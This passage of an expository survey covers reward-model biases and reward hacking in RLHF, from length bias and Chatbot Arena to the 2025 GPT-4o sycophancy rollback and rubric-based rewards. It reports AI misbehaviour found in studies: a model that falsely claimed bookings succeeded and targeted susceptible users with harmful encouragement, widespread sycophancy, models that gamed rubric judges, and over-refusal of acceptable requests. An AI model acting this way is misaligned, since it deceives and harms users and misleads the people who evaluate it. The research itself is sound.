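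Shorter answers are likely to sound more confident, because hedging takes words. Suppose half of a model's answers are long and half are short, and that 30% of the long ones and 80% of the short ones sound confident. Overall, 55% sound confident. If a length penalty multiplies the odds of a short answer by four, 80% of answers will be short and 70% will sound confident, even though the penalty doesn't depend on confidence.

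Lamparth and colleagues saw this pattern when they tuned a 3-billion-parameter model with a strong open reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. As they increased the penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence also predicted correctness less well. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Tuning without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. But the rise in confidence was small compared with the loss of accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. Pressure to be brief may have hurt accuracy directly.

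They also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't reliably detect the problem, even if the tester knows each answer's true quality. Their proof uses four cases with identical test data and rewards but different base policies. In the first, the correction succeeds. In the second, quality improves but a second bias grows. The third is a case of substitution, and in the fourth, quality falls without any other bias changing. The example above shows why the base policy matters. If short and long answers had been equally likely to sound confident, the same penalty wouldn't have changed confidence.

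According to a second theorem, developers can tell these cases apart by comparing models tuned with the old and new rewards, provided they measure true quality and every irrelevant feature. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and its condition is hard to meet because nobody has a complete list of features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend, as a practical minimum, tracking length, confidence and sycophancy in the answers of at least two different models.

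They found no published correction that met this standard. Of the 30 papers they surveyed, five involved methods that lowered true quality in at least one setting. Twelve reported better answers after tuning but didn't measure enough other features, and the remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of the tuned answers.

They also retested *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), which estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. In the original tests, this raised the scores of 33 reward models on a standard benchmark by an average of 3.11 points. In the retest, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But tuning and best-of-N selection compare answers to the same prompt. In those comparisons, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was stronger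 than their original length bias, whichever direction that had been. One reward model also became 3.6 points worse at selecting correct solutions to math problems.

### Biases that yield to correction

Fein and colleagues corrected some of these biases inside the reward model. For length, they took pairs of correct answers to math problems, one concise and one verbose, and recorded the reward model's internal activity for each. The difference between the two averages is a direction, p, that represents verbosity. Before the model turns its activity h into a score, they replace h with

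h − α × (p · h) × p,

where p has length 1. With α = 1, this removes all of the activity along that direction.

The oldest of the five reward models had the classic bias toward long answers. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one, probably because their developers had filtered the training data to remove length bias. The correction reduced both biases. When the reward models chose among 64 answers, it lowered the average size of the within-prompt correlation with length from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

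The same method reduced the penalty for uncertainty and, in three of the models, a preference for options in certain positions. Sycophancy was harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model could answer correctly, the model favored the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. Removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to side with users who were right. A weak preference for the writing styles of particular language models also seemed too complex for this kind of correction.

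Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, instead correct for bias while learning from the raters' votes. They assume that rater k adds a personal bonus θₖ to any answer with a feature the developer has named, such as being long. For a long answer A and a short answer B,

P(rater k prefers A) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ).

Training fits the bonuses and the language model at the same time. If a rater usually favors long answers, their vote for a long answer changes the model less than their vote for a short one.

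The first test of BA-DPO used artificial votes that favored answers signed with certain names. Ordinary DPO raised the share of favored signatures from about half to between 96% and 99%, and BA-DPO removed 81–95% of that shift. The next test used about 31,000 judgments from 227 real raters. DPO made a small model's answers 96 tokens longer and an 8-billion-parameter model's 68 tokens longer, and BA-DPO removed about half of each increase. A single bonus shared by all raters worked about as well as a separate bonus for each rater, since the language model can't adapt its answers to a rater it has no information about.

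An older method, R-DPO, removed 77–89% of the extra length but left the models favoring shorter answers. At the strength its developers published, the small model's answers collapsed to 138 tokens, and the share with Markdown formatting, such as bold type and lists, rose to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO. Ferrara and colleagues see this as bias substitution. Their own method avoids it only for features the developer names.

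### When the longer answer is better

All these corrections risk removing something people want. Longer answers often contain more evidence or explanation, and some users ask for detail. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which also proposes a correction, states that human preferences may depend on length.

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested two corrections for length bias on WebGPT. One balanced the data by length. The other, ODIN, trained separate quality and length scores and discarded the length score. On pairs where raters had chosen the longer answer, an ordinary reward model wrongly scored the shorter one higher 19% of the time, while the corrected models did so 44% and 45% of the time.

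Part of this rise comes from the test's design. A reward model that always chose the longer answer would make no mistakes on these pairs, so almost any reduction in length bias will look harmful. On the remaining pairs, the corrections lowered the failure rate from 64% to 37% and 39%. Overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1% and 57.9%, which is fairer evidence against the corrections. But accuracy here means agreement with the raters, so removing a bias the model shares with them would also lower it.

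Bu and colleagues' method keeps the length score and learns from each prompt how much weight to give it. It failed on 30% of pairs where raters had chosen the longer answer, and its overall accuracy was 63.2%. With GPT-4o as the judge, a language model tuned with this method won 37% of comparisons against one tuned with the ordinary reward model and lost 28%. Its answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the other model, so GPT-4o can't simply have been rewarding length. These results are good evidence that the right length depends on the question.

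### Telling a bias from a preference

One proposed test varies length while holding content fixed. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs of answers designed to separate content from verbosity, much as Zhang and colleagues did for formatting. Such pairs can show that a feature influences a choice, but not that the choice is mistaken. Readers who find a list easier to follow have a good reason to prefer it, even when the words are the same. Length is also harder to isolate than bold type, because extra words usually add content or make the existing content harder to find.

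Errors are easier to identify when questions have an answer key. A reward model is in error if it prefers a wrong answer because it is shorter or sounds more certain. Fein and colleagues used this standard to test a correction for stated confidence. At full strength, the correction raised the correlation between the confidence one reward model favored and the answer's correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For another model, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, because that model's preference for confidence had contained useful information. The developer couldn't have known which model to correct without an answer key, and most requests for advice or explanation don't have one.

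Giving raters more time would help with some of these cases. If they stop preferring an answer once they have checked its claims, they first chose it by a shortcut. In Wen and colleagues' question task, the answer key came from people who had read the passages without a time limit. But the extra time is expensive, and raters may still prefer flattery or attractive formatting however long they reflect.

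Disagreement between raters can show how much their length biases differ, but not how large each bias is. If two answers are equally good apart from length, one rater might choose the longer answer 75% of the time and another 60% of the time. Their log odds of choosing it are then 1.10 and 0.41. Two explanations predict the same votes. Length may have no value, in which case both raters are biased by those amounts, or the extra length may be worth 0.41, in which case the second rater is unbiased and the first is biased by 0.69.

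Ferrara and colleagues prove in general that votes can reveal how raters' biases differ, but not how much of a shared preference is bias. By default, their method keeps the feature as common as it was in the base policy, but a developer can choose another target. They call this choice normative and say the data can't determine it. They also suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgments by people known to be unbiased, but the developer would first have to decide whose taste for long answers counts as unbiased.

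## User votes as a reward and the 2025 ChatGPT rollback

Developers can decide whose taste should count by asking the person who will use the answer, who also knows what the question meant. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives other reasons for developers' interest in user feedback. The feedback is free, so developers can keep training without paying for labels. Pleasing users is also good for business, and feedback from individuals could help a chatbot adapt to each of them. The supply is large, since about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT by the spring of 2025.

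Users usually rate an answer right after reading it, before they act on it. At that point, their votes are a more reliable sign of whether they liked the answer than of whether it was correct.

### What users' signals record

The simplest signal is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. The vote doesn't show whether a better answer was possible, and standard RLHF can't use it directly because it needs comparisons between pairs of answers. Other methods, such as Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), learn from separate good and bad examples. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a user can give a thumbs-up without noticing a mistake. People who vote may also be unusually pleased or annoyed.

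Side-by-side votes add the missing comparison between answers, but voters still see only what is on the screen and may respond to things other than the answer. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting.

In an A/B test, a developer gives some users a new model and others the old one, then compares overall results such as the share of thumbs-up votes. If the developer assigns users at random, the test is good evidence of the new model's effects. But it covers only the outcomes the developer measures, and an average can hide serious harm to a small group.

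Usage data don't require users to vote, but they are harder to interpret than votes. A person may stop sending messages because the problem is solved or because they have given up. Daily visits may mean that a chatbot is useful or that the user has come to depend on it.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known collection of side-by-side votes is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names. The operators fit the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes, estimating one strength per model instead of one reward per answer. On the site's scale, a model with a 400-point lead has 10 to 1 odds of winning a vote. A model with a 100-point lead is therefore expected to win 64% of votes, and one with a 10-point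 lead only about 51%.

Voters' fondness for long, formatted answers affects these ratings too. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction called style control, which adds a term to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference).

The regression estimates the models' strengths, in log odds, together with γ, the effect of style. For length, the style difference is the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. The full regression has similar terms for headers, bold type and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and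 the largest Llama 3.1 model rose in the rankings.

Li and colleagues point out that the correction relies on observational data, so it may also take away credit for useful length. The operators adopted it anyway, and LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists it as the default view for text in late October 2026.

### Llama 4 and private testing

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on Arena. An "experimental chat version" of Maverick had earned that rank. The standard version later came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

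In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labeled this one experimental. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

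Style control lowered the experimental Maverick only from second to fifth, which suggests that voters responded to more than length and formatting. Tone probably mattered too, since the model also dropped in rank when Arena added emojis and sentiment to the correction, and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The fall to 32nd place looks more dramatic than it was because many models had similar scores.

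A company can tailor a model to voters more easily if it can try several versions and publish only the best score, which is best-of-N selection applied to whole models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Arena allowed this. They identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025.

To test the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the difference was noise, since both scores had error margins of roughly 20 points. That is true, but publishing only the higher of two noisy scores is still misleading.

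The size of the advantage depends on how much of the difference between variants is luck. If a company tests 27 identical copies, each with a standard error of 10 points (about what those margins imply), the top copy will score about 20 points too high on average, and fresh votes after release will remove the whole advantage. If the variants also differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner will score about 28 points above the average variant, and about 14 of those points will remain however many people vote.

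The two sides disagreed widely about the size of the gain. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues put it at about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points for 10 variants in another. The operators fairly objected that the result depended on a spread the researchers had chosen. Their own estimate was 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived, but it covers only gains from luck. The operators regard any lasting gain as a real improvement, and LMArena has called it "a positive thing" when testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. Maverick's emoticons were an improvement by this standard, but whether a lasting gain is a real improvement depends on why people prefer the winner.

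Companies also receive conversations from Arena, which they can train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena's operators noted that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much live ratings would rise. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The operators denied favoring large companies and said any developer could test variants if there was room.

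Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several private variants and withdraw them. Arena lists only models that are publicly available or due for release within two weeks, and developers must confirm that any early version is identical to the one they will release. The site marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. These rules address lucky scores and substitutions like Meta's, but not tuning a model to voters' tastes.

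### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28 and explained in two posts what had happened.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that the weights on these signals shape the model's behavior. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

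Before launch, the usual tests of the model's abilities and behavior generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company gave the favorable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update.

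Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers this the biggest mistake. But the testers' doubts were vague, and it isn't obvious that a company should cancel a launch because of them. A more basic flaw was that the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which training had just begun to use as a reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on such a test. Ziegler and colleagues had the same problem in 2019, when the raters who had rewarded copied summaries also graded the final model.

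OpenAI was much less certain about the cause than about the events. Its "early assessment" was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together made the model more sycophantic. It believed that they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The posts don't report the obvious experiment of repeating the training without the thumbs signal and comparing the two models.

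The explanation is plausible, because a modest change in weights can reverse which answer has the higher reward. Even a useful signal can do harm if adding it reduces the influence of a better one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. If the base policy gives both equally often, tuning at β = 5 produces the flattering answer 12% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second.

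It is also unclear how new this use of thumbs data was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the data this way before, since it had collected it for years. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes thumbs feedback as an ordinary part of shaping the model. OpenAI may have used it less directly in earlier versions.

OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of the full rollout. Late on Sunday, April 27, it tried to limit the effects by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

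OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over behavior or personality problems, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. It promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality, which may help people who dislike flattery but does little for those who enjoy it.

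### Training a model on susceptible users

Five months before the rollback, Williams and colleagues had shown in simulation how training on user feedback could go wrong. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model already tuned for safety, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. After each round of training, the new model talked to more users and learned from their ratings.

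Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When users wanted to do something violent or take drugs, the model learned to encourage them. In the booking task, an error prevented the model from making a reservation, but users couldn't see the error message. They gave poor ratings when the model reported the failure, so it learned to claim success.

The most worrying result came from a test in which only 2% of the users in the conversations about personal problems rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions, even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible, and gave them harmful answers while treating everyone else appropriately. If all of these users received harmful answers, 98% of conversations would still look normal, and the average rating would go up. Paid raters are less exposed to this kind of targeting because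 a model usually has no information about who will rate its answers.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not detect the change. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training total, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce harmful encouragement.

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about reservations and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had become another proxy, and it caught lies more reliably than discouragement.

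The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad answers, so the experiment shows what training may do if such users exist, but not how common they are. The effect also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

### What flattery does to real users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered evidence from real people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first tested 11 models on requests for personal advice, and the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. One set of requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

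The researchers then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In one, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read an AI response that either supported or criticized them. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares average ratings from people who received supportive answers with those from people who received critical ones.

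| Rating | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

Participants also trusted the supportive chatbot more. They described the supportive and critical chatbots as objective or fair about equally often, so many apparently mistook the supportive one's flattery for an impartial opinion.

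The comparison group makes these effects hard to interpret. In the live experiment, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Neither gave a balanced view, so part of the gap may reflect a dislike of being condemned. Some participants may also have been right about their own conflicts, in which case the critical chatbot misled them. The researchers also measured stated willingness to apologize minutes after the chat, rather than actual apologies.

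A developer who used either quality scores or users' plans to return as a reward would still have favored the supportive chatbot, although people who talked to it were less willing to make peace. This makes OpenAI's explanation more believable, but it doesn't prove that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data caused the GPT-4o problem.

### Waiting for a later verdict

In its shorter post, OpenAI blamed the update on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not define long-term satisfaction, give a time span or explain how it would measure it. The idea is appealing because users may discover later that a response was false. For example, a traveler who approved of a chatbot's claim to have booked a reservation will no longer approve after arriving at the airport without one.

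But a delay only helps if the user learns something in the meantime. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice not to apologize may lose a friend and never connect the two. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery raised participants' intention to return at least as much as it raised their ratings of the answer, even though intention to return is closer to long-term use.

Later feedback can even reward harm. In one of Williams and colleagues' tasks, simulated users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation, so the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup was unrealistic, but feedback given days or weeks later could have the same effect whenever the pleasure comes before the damage. They saw no significant increase in harm when they optimized over as many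 as ten steps of conversation instead of one or two, perhaps because training became unstable.

Surveys of long-term satisfaction also miss unhappy users who have left. Suppose 100 people try each of two chatbots. The flattering one keeps 80 of them, 90% of whom are satisfied, and the honest one keeps 95, 80% of whom are satisfied. The flattering chatbot would score higher in a survey of current users, even though it has fewer satisfied users (72 versus 76). A developer can avoid this mistake by tracking everyone who tried the chatbot, but would still have to work out how much of their later satisfaction came from it.

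When a developer can check the result, measuring what happened is more promising than measuring how the user feels. Arena's newer rankings have moved partly in this direction. In July 2026, Arena introduced a leaderboard that combines votes with checks of factual claims, which receive a default weight of 25%. Its ranking of agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, no longer uses side-by-side votes. According to Arena, it counts whether users mark a task as a success, whether their praise outnumbers their complaints and whether they accept the agent's corrections. It also measures how well agents recover from command-line errors, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but most of the other signals still record immediate reactions.

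In November 2026, the operators went further with a separate index of agents' misconduct. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, the index had relied on users to object when something went wrong. Judge models from several companies now review whole sessions, including the tool calls, against written principles that define each kind of failure, and flag a session when most of them agree. In one example, a user asks for slides that include everything in their notes, and the agent covers seven of the eight points but presents the slides as complete. A satisfied user might never notice the missing point. The new method found more failures in most models, although the rankings stayed broadly the same. Its results depend on the written principles and on how the judge models apply them.

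## Written principles and rubrics in place of ratings

Arena's operators wrote principles for judging agents in 2026, but developers had been training models on written principles since 2022. Written principles let people see and debate what is being rewarded, which nobody can work out by reading tens of thousands of votes. A judge, usually another language model, still has to apply the principles to each answer.

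### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic using human ratings of helpfulness but none of harm. Their "constitution" was a list of 16 short principles, which they used in two stages.

In the first stage, a model corrected its own answers. The researchers took an assistant tuned only for helpfulness and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. In one prompt, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the assistant recommended an app. The researchers then told it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer and rewrite the answer accordingly. In its revision, the assistant called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The assistant critiqued and revised its answer to each prompt four times, using a randomly drawn principle each time. The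 researchers then trained a fresh model to imitate the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

The second stage was RLHF with a judge model in place of the raters. The model from the first stage generated two answers to a prompt, and the judge chose between them according to a randomly drawn principle. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The label was the judge's probability for each answer, so a close call could count as 55–45 rather than as a win. The reward model was trained on about 183,000 of these comparisons and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness.

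Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human ratings. It also almost never gave evasive answers. But some of this advantage probably came from a change in the criterion. The earlier raters had judged harm alone, which rewarded evasive answers, while those who evaluated the finished models were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one. Training on human ratings collected under the new instructions might have produced much of the same improvement.

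The model could also game the new reward. With too much training, it scolded users or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did limiting the judge's confidence. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the tuned model's answers became more extreme. The researchers therefore restricted the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. In the Bradley-Terry formula, lowering a label from 99% to 60% reduces the target reward gap from 4.6 to 0.41.

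### Rules that a grader can check

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harmful. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted tighter control over OpenAI's models. They had also had problems with human raters, some of whom favored answers that gave people at risk of self-harm a US hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country.

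The team broke its safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer criticizes the user's values". For each statement i, a grader model estimates the probability φᵢ that it is true of an answer. Then

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

To find the weights w, the team had a model write good, flawed and unacceptable answers to each prompt. The team then fitted the weights so that, as far as possible, each better answer outscored each worse one by at least 1 point. Suppose the ordinary reward model scores a judgmental refusal 0.5 points above a polite one, and the grader is certain which one is judgmental. If the answers differ in no other way, the weight on judgmental language has to be −1.5 or lower for the polite refusal to win by at least 1 point.

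The method needed only 518 answers labeled by people, which the team used to refine the grader's instructions. Researchers then compared three models' answers without knowing which model had written them:

| Safety training | Answers without disallowed content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

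The model trained with rule-based rewards was slightly less safe than the one trained on human ratings, but it made far fewer needless refusals. The human-rating data had already been corrected after a first attempt. That first dataset contained too few examples in which refusing was the wrong answer, and the model tuned on it refused every acceptable request in the test set. With rule-based rewards, the grader penalizes needless refusals whenever they occur in training.

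This method depends on a capable grader. The largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 44%. Mu and colleagues also expect the method to be harder to use for tasks like essay writing, where the qualities that matter are hard to turn into yes-or-no statements.

### A rubric for every prompt

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, took on open-ended questions in medicine and science by writing a separate rubric for each prompt. A language model, usually working from a reference answer, wrote 7 to 20 items and labeled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. These labels carried weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A judge model checks each item, and

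reward = total weight of the satisfied items / total weight of all items.

Pitfalls are worded as mistakes the answer avoids, so avoiding one earns its weight.

Gunjal and colleagues tested several versions on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric instead raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written by people did about as well as those written by a model. The judge in this test read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, an approach that also did best in the main experiments. The researchers warn that fixed weighted sums can be brittle.

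HealthBench is scored with rubrics too, which may favor a model trained on them. But the method also improved results on a multiple-choice science test, so the model had not just learned to score well with rubric graders.

### A full score for a bad answer

Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever", and the rubric has four items (invented for this example):

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains when a fever needs urgent medical care | 1.0 |
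| Asks for the baby's age and temperature | 0.7 |
| Mentions giving fluids | 0.3 |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 |

A ten-page answer covers everything on the list, along with the biology of fever and several home remedies. The warning that a baby under three months old with a fever needs urgent care appears on page nine. This answer scores 2.9/2.9, or 1. A three-sentence answer that opens with the warning and asks for the baby's age and temperature, but doesn't mention fluids, scores 2.6/2.9, or 0.90. Training favors the long answer, even though the short one is much better for a frightened parent, who may never reach page nine.

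The weighted sum also lets small items make up for a vital one. An answer that contains only the warning scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, because it also avoids aspirin. An answer that satisfies every item except the warning gets the same score.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a real case with the same prompt. After training on weighted sums of medical rubric items, a 4-billion-parameter model gave the parent a 10,900-character answer. It failed both criteria that physicians had written for this case, including one that required the advice to seek care not to be buried in a long text. Across all the medical prompts, training raised the model's score from 26.6 to 32.1 on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Its score on separate physician-written criteria, which measured whether answers were appropriate, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

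A judge model, not clinicians, assigned both scores. But when two judge models compared answers without a rubric, they also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one 66% of the time and the other 94%.

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training started. They edited the untrained model's answers and had the judge score them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

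One remedy is to group related rubric items and give credit only if an answer satisfies the whole group. This raised the appropriateness score from 26.0 to 34.9 without changing the items' wording. Having the judge score the whole list at once, as Gunjal and colleagues had done, raised it to 36.7. Making answers 42% shorter barely helped, so length alone wasn't the cause. None of these versions came close to the untrained model's 54.1, although that model also left out more of what the detailed rubrics asked for. On writing tasks, however, the ordinary weighted sum made answers more appropriate, and the researchers could not establish why.

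### Gaming the judge and gaming the rubric

A model can earn undeserved credit because the judge misapplies a rubric item or because the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two problems separately.

To study judge errors, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they asked three leading models to check the items for which the trained model had newly earned credit. With the weak judge, all three rejected 39% of the new credits on medical questions early in training and 65% later. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

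Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They passed answers that met only half of a two-part item, gave credit for claims that were not in the answer, or accepted a related topic in place of the required one. Another candidate judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was far too generous overall, wrongly passing answers in 37% of its verdicts on medical items and wrongly failing them in only 1%.

The other problem remained even with a stronger judge. When given the rubric, the three leading models preferred the answers of the medical model trained with that judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while lowering factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

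Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics put too much weight on things to include. About 90% of the weight went to including things such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% went to checking accuracy or avoiding unwanted content. This imbalance is understandable because an expert can list ten facts that belong in a good answer but can't list every way an answer might mislead.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to how scores are added up. Its evidence is stronger on this point because the researchers changed only how the items were combined. But this change recovered less than two-fifths of the lost appropriateness, so missing items could also explain much of the loss.

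Researchers are also trying to detect the problem during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge so they can tell when a model starts exploiting them. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the tuned model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. This likelihood stopped improving at about the time the three leading models' scores peaked, while the weak judge's reward kept rising.

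Other methods change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty items before training begins. It describes *Rubric Dropout* (2026) as leaving out some items at random at each step so that the model never optimizes the same rubric twice. Dropping items may make a rubric harder to game, but it can't add items that are missing from the rubric.

### A constitution that discouraged sycophancy

Even a clear instruction may not be reflected in the reward. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (September 2026) used a Claude model to turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 rubric items, and used 89 of them in their experiments. Three open models each scored a set of answers on these items, then ranked the same answers with the full constitution in view. The researchers then fitted one weight per item so that the weighted sum of an answer's scores best predicted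 its rank.

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward fitted to Gemma 3 12B's rankings gave it a positive weight, meaning that if two answers scored equally on everything else, the more sycophantic one earned more reward. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B, so this is not a general result about constitutions. All three models were given the same text, and Gemma most likely applied it differently.

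The sycophancy item was better designed than a simple check for praise because it did not penalize deserved praise. The grader removed the user's opinion from the prompt, obtained a fresh answer and compared it with the original. It counted the original as sycophantic only if its judgment was closer than the fresh answer's to what the user wanted to hear.

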